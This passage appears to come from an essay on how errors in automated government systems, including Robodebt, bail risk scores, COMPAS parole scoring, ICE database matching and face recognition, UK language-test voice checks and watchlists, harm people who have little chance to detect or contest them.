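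Robodebt probably ended soonest because its flaw was easy to explain. Anyone could check the arithmetic on one person's payslips and see that the same method would fail for others. Horizon's bugs appeared only in certain circumstances, and a sub-postmaster could rarely recreate them. AI errors will often be hard to recreate too, especially if an agency updates the model and doesn't keep the old version.

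### One error in thousands of separate cases

Many sub-postmasters recalled Post Office staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Someone who hears this may reasonably suspect a dishonest employee or their own bookkeeping before suspecting the software. The Post Office could see complaints from all its branches and could have compared them.

The rise in Post Office convictions alone should have prompted a check. Mayer Brown cites 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, and more than 900 from 1999 to 2015, or over 50 a year. Chance can't explain a rise that large. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could have been exposing theft that paper accounts had missed, or it could have been reporting shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office needed to find out which explanation was right.

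A random sample can be enough for this. If 5% of shortfalls are false and investigators can recognize a false one when they examine it closely, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

For one sub-postmaster with one shortfall, the chance that the software caused it would be only 5%, and a sceptical court might well assume theft. The evidence for a fault becomes very strong only when someone looks at many cases together.

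Australia's department had effectively done this in its 2014 analysis. It had the evidence but also expected large savings from the scheme. Agencies that profit from an error, or would have to admit it, shouldn't be the only ones able to see all the cases.

Publishing rulings would help, but most people who receive a debt notice won't search a tribunal's website. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses a case about its method either to appeal promptly or to stop using the method and write to everyone affected. If that rule had applied to Carney's ruling in March 2017, an appeal would have led to a public decision on averaging, or Robodebt would have ended, more than two years earlier.

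## Detention, parole and immigration decisions

People had weeks to answer a Robodebt notice, but a judge can decide within minutes whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail, and an immigration officer can decide on the street whether to detain someone who left their papers at home. In both cases, the person has often not spoken to a lawyer yet. These decisions also require far less proof than a conviction. To hold someone after an arrest, the state may need only probable cause and a prediction that the person might miss court or commit another crime.

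### How judges use bail scores

Many US courts give judges a risk score to help them predict how a defendant will behave if released before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which works from a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags people who seem more likely to commit a violent crime. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail.

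*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up online. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything, so if the officer's account rested on a false face match, the judge would probably not find out. For a randomly chosen group of defendants, the judge also saw the PSA.

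Without the PSA score, judges released 20% of the people for whom it would have recommended release without cash bail. With the score, they released 28% (both percentages are calculated from the trial's figures). The score made judges more lenient, but they still set bail for most of the people it recommended releasing. It is hard to say whether they were wrong to do so.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

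Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and detains 40. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Decision | Would get into trouble if released | Would stay out of trouble if released | What the court's records show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released (60) | 9 | 51 | 9 failures and 51 successes |
| Detained (40) | 12 | 28 | Nothing about how these people would have behaved |

The court finds out about the nine people whom the judge should perhaps have detained, but not about the 28 who sat in jail unnecessarily. Its records would look the same if there had been five of them, or 38. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses bail to explain it.

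Court records can be very misleading because defendants who are denied bail are in custody and can rarely miss court. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail missed court, typically because of an event such as an escape or a death. A program that learned from these records without accounting for detention would treat the defendants judges trusted least as almost certain to appear in court.

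Developers can assume that everyone in jail would have missed court, leave detained people out of the data, or guess from similar people whom judges released. Steging and Zbiegień tried five approaches and found that the choice of approach changed the predictions more than the type of model did. Each approach relies on assumptions that nobody can verify and a defendant can't disprove, because they concern what detained people would have done if released.

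The missing information may affect judges too. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarizes a study of bail decisions in one US city. After some judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants soon fell by about 12 percentage points. Nothing comparable pushes judges toward leniency, since nobody can show them that a defendant they detained would have behaved well.

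If courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can compare strict and lenient judges to estimate how many detained people would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom nine get into trouble, and a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 14 do. The 20 extra releases led to five extra failures, so 15 of those 20 people stayed out of trouble. This assumes that the lenient judge would also release everyone the strict judge released. The method can show that a court detains too many people, but it can't identify which of them should have been released.

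### Do the scores reduce detention?

Introducing risk assessment scores in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months, according to Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

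The recommendation itself seems to influence judges, not just the risk score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. One likely reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant commits a crime.

The foundation that paid for the PSA reported in 2014 that the share of defendants released in Kentucky had risen from 68% to 70%. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, cites a 2014 publication to say that releases there rose by 70% while crime by released defendants fell by 15%. The 70% increase is almost certainly a mistake, because a release rate of 68% can't rise by 70%.

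In New York City, judges often depart from the advice of the local tool, which predicts whether people will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments between 2021 and 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that advice in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. In some of these cases, they may not have looked at the advice.

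Of the people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. This suggests that judges were too strict, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the people they detained might have been less likely to attend. The racial gap in bail decisions is harder to defend. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail for 44% of Black defendants and 29% of white ones. Differences in charges, criminal history and other factors explain all but about six percentage points of this gap.

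*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a Wisconsin trial of the PSA in which the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions when the two differed. In such cases, a judge's freedom to disagree can protect a defendant, provided the judge has good reasons.

Most judges in the city that NBER describes apparently didn't have good reasons for overriding the algorithm. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the full study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better and were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's drug problems.

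Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use the scores better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendant misconduct changed little.

The wording of a score can also mislead judges. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probability behind the label "high risk". In Utah, when the PSA's recommendation and the judge's decision were both against release without bail, 23% of defendants were rearrested within two years. Time in jail lowers that figure, but many people would probably expect "high risk" to mean much more than one in four.

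Even an accurate risk score predicts only what will happen if a judge releases someone, and the judge also needs to know what difference detention would make. Imai and colleagues point out that some people would be rearrested whatever the judge did, and that bail makes others more likely to be rearrested. Losing a job while in jail might be one reason.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

A single case can't show that a prediction was wrong. If a man is given a 30% chance of missing court and he turns up, he may be one of the 70 in 100 who would. A wrong input is easier to prove. If the form lists three convictions and the man has one, his court record can prove the error. But he first has to see the form, and then show that the mistake changed his score.

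Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in a New York robbery in which an employee died. By July 2016 he had spent 26 years in prison and had not broken a prison rule for a decade. The parole board turned him down that month, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", according to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017).

A staff member had answered yes to question 19 on Rodríguez's COMPAS form, which was whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The company that makes COMPAS kept the weight of each answer secret, so Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers differed from his only on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 after staff changed the answer to that question from yes to no.

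The coordinator who handled the assessments agreed in writing that the answer should change, but Rodríguez never received a new score. In January 2017 another panel granted him parole with the old score still in his file, Washington Monthly reports. The wrong answer may have delayed his parole by six months, though the first panel might have refused him anyway.

Few people could have investigated their score this way. Rodríguez had known some of the other prisoners for years, and they trusted him with their results. A defendant who gets a bail score the day after an arrest has neither those contacts nor the time.

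Mistakes that free a dangerous person are more likely to come out than a typing mistake that keeps a harmless person in jail, which usually prompts no investigation. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* says that people with long criminal histories sometimes get low COMPAS scores, and cites a case in which a data error in another scoring system contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder. A murder investigation may uncover such an error.

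Refusals of parole are also too common to attract attention. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reports that boards in some US states reject eight out of ten applicants, who then wait between one and 15 years for another hearing. Rodríguez had a second panel that could look past his score. But in Louisiana, ProPublica reports, prisoners can't get a parole hearing at all if a program called TIGER rates their risk too high. The program uses facts they can't change and doesn't count any effort at rehabilitation.

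### Removal before review

Immigration cases have fewer checks than criminal ones. Deportation counts as a civil matter in the US, so the government doesn't have to provide a lawyer. Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer studied 1.2 million cases decided between 2007 and 2012 and found that 37% of immigrants had a lawyer, but only 14% of those in detention did. People charged with immigration crimes do get a lawyer, but almost all of them plead guilty.

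Under expedited removal, immigration officers can order certain people deported without a court hearing, sometimes within days. Someone who is wrongly deported can still try to contest the decision, but from another country, possibly without their documents or the money for a lawyer. Removal therefore makes any later check less likely.

### The students in the crime database

Universities record the status of foreign students in a federal database called SEVIS. Officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs it, ended students' records themselves about six times in 2024 and about 5,500 times in the first months of 2025.

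Andre Watson, an ICE official, explained the increase at a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. His staff had run the names of nearly 1.3 million students through a national crime database in two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits, checked whether each hit was the same person as the student, and sent about 6,400 names to the State Department. The department revoked more than 3,000 visas and told ICE to terminate the students' records, including those of students whose visas had already expired.

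The staff seem to have been fairly good at catching mistaken identities, since more than half of the hits dropped out. The larger error was to infer that students had broken the terms of their visas because they were in the crime database, which includes missing people and people arrested but never convicted. Akshar Patel, who brought the case, had only a speeding ticket, which he had disclosed in his visa application, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

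Officials terminated the record of Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate in Texas, over a shoplifting charge that a court had dismissed two years earlier. Her entry in the spreadsheet they used was marked "DISMISSED." In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* that the termination was arbitrary and unlawful. Watson had testified in the Patel case that his staff reviewed the hits case by case. If they did, the review did not catch the dismissal.

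This error was corrected in three weeks, while Robodebt took more than four years to end. ICE terminated Bushireddy's record on April 4, 2025, and her university told her the next day. She sued on April 11 and won a temporary order on April 21. After many similar orders around the country, the government restored the terminated records en masse on April 25, AIP reports.

The students had several advantages over people with a Robodebt. Their universities told them immediately, and they stood to lose their studies and their right to stay, so a lawsuit was worth bringing. Their cases were also very similar. One of Patel's lawyers represented about 125 students, none of whom the government had warned. A lawyer who spoke to NPR thought the government gave in because it "got tired of losing" (Michigan Public, *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*, 2025).

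The judge in Bushireddy's case noted that only students with enough money could sue. Restoring all the records also helped students who couldn't afford to sue, but it came too late for anyone who had already obeyed the instruction to leave the country, and it didn't restore the visas. A student who goes home to see a sick parent needs a new visa to return, and US courts can't review the decision to revoke the old one. The State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, according to AIP, and it is unclear whether officials still rely on simple database matches.

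### Face scans on the street

ICE and Border Patrol officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. It draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026). With that many images, look-alikes are a risk here too.

The order of the searches makes a false face match more dangerous. According to a government document described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app first compares the person's face, and lets the officer take fingerprints if it finds no match. Fingerprints are usually much better evidence of identity, but the officer may never take them if the app wrongly matches the face.

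During one immigration raid, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for the same woman, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The error was obvious only because officers scanned her more than once, since a single scan would have given them one wrong name and no sign of a problem. The mistake became public because journalists obtained an official's testimony, and somebody deported after one scan would be unlikely to get such attention.

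Face scans can also clear people. Agents in Chicago stopped a man named Gutiérrez, who had no identification with him, and didn't believe his account. They accepted that he had papers after photographing his face, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. That benefits someone who would otherwise have spent a night in detention, though people with the right documents shouldn't need a face scan to be believed.

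Officers may be less willing to accept evidence against a match. According to Common Dreams, Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE officials told him that a match is "definitive" and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as an alien. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) describes at least one reported case in which ICE wrongly judged a US citizen deportable based on "biometric confirmation of his identity". The letter also reports that Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

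ICE's approach to birth certificates is hard to justify. A birth certificate can be forged or belong to someone else, but an official can verify it. If ICE ignores it, most citizens have no other way to challenge an error on the spot.

Older citizenship checks that didn't use face recognition made similar mistakes. Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen born in California, was in a Los Angeles jail in 2012 when ICE asked the jail to hold him for possible deportation. A database wrongly listed his birthplace as Mexico. ICE withdrew the request after he sued. In 2019 a federal judge found the databases too unreliable to justify such requests on their own, but an appeals court overturned the judge's order in 2020 and sent the case back. Gonzalez had lawyers who could pursue the case for years. A citizen held in jail for two extra days and then released has much less reason to sue, and may never learn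 which record was wrong.

### British language tests and asylum interviews

Britain removed people from the country based on voice recognition more than a decade ago. In 2014 a BBC investigation found organized cheating at some centres for an English test that foreign students took for their visas. The testing company used voice recognition software, followed by human listeners, to look for people who had sat the test for others. It classed 58% of about 58,000 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, according to a 2019 National Audit Office report.

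Some students had certainly cheated, but because the method cast doubt on 97% of tests, the Home Office should have had it independently checked before cancelling anyone's visa. The auditors concluded that some people might have been wrongly accused and unfairly removed. Many of the students could appeal only after leaving the UK, when it would have been harder to get the recording or an expert to examine it.

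The Home Office has been more careful with a newer language model tool that summarizes asylum interviews. The department's 2025 evaluation found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and officials removed those from the pilot. The tool saved staff an average of 23 minutes per case. Outside the pilot, a busy official might spend little of that time checking the summary against the transcript. Applicants who don't see the summary can't point out an omission, such as a threat from the police in their home country.

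### Watchlists and other secret decisions

Someone on a government watchlist may not find out that they are on it, whereas the students got a message from their university and people whom officers scan on the street know they were scanned. A traveller who faces extra questions at every border can't easily tell whether they are on a list, have a name similar to one on it, or were picked at random.

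Face scans can feed such systems. The ACLU cites government documents showing that photos from Mobile Fortify go into the Automated Targeting System, the basis for many of the Department of Homeland Security's watchlists, even if the person is a citizen or the search finds no match. Illinois says in a January 2026 lawsuit that the department keeps the data for 15 years, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from Maine show how information about people in ICE's files can reach border screening.

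In July 2026, three people who had watched immigration officers at work sued the Department of Homeland Security. They allege that it illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted-traveller programs, which give approved travellers faster border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). Losing a membership is a visible sign that something has changed, but an observer who had never joined a program would have had no such warning that officials might have recorded them too.

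US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding can ask whether they are on the No Fly List, but other foreigners generally can't find out. Going to court is slow even for citizens. Yonas Fikre, an American on the list, sued in 2013. The government took him off it in 2016, much as Australia cancelled the debts of people who sued over Robodebt, and argued that this ended the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that his case could continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for similar reasons.

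In the clearest known watchlist error, an FBI agent investigating Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, put her on the No Fly List in 2004 by misreading a form's instructions and ticking the wrong boxes. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She was allowed to fly home, but the government later revoked her visa. The agent realized his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013.

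Like Glenn Rodríguez, Ibrahim was harmed by a wrong answer on a form. Rodríguez could compare his form with other prisoners', but Ibrahim had to litigate for years, against government claims of secrecy, to learn that hers existed. Someone abroad who is refused a first US visa because of a similar mistake would usually be unable to question the agent through a lawsuit.
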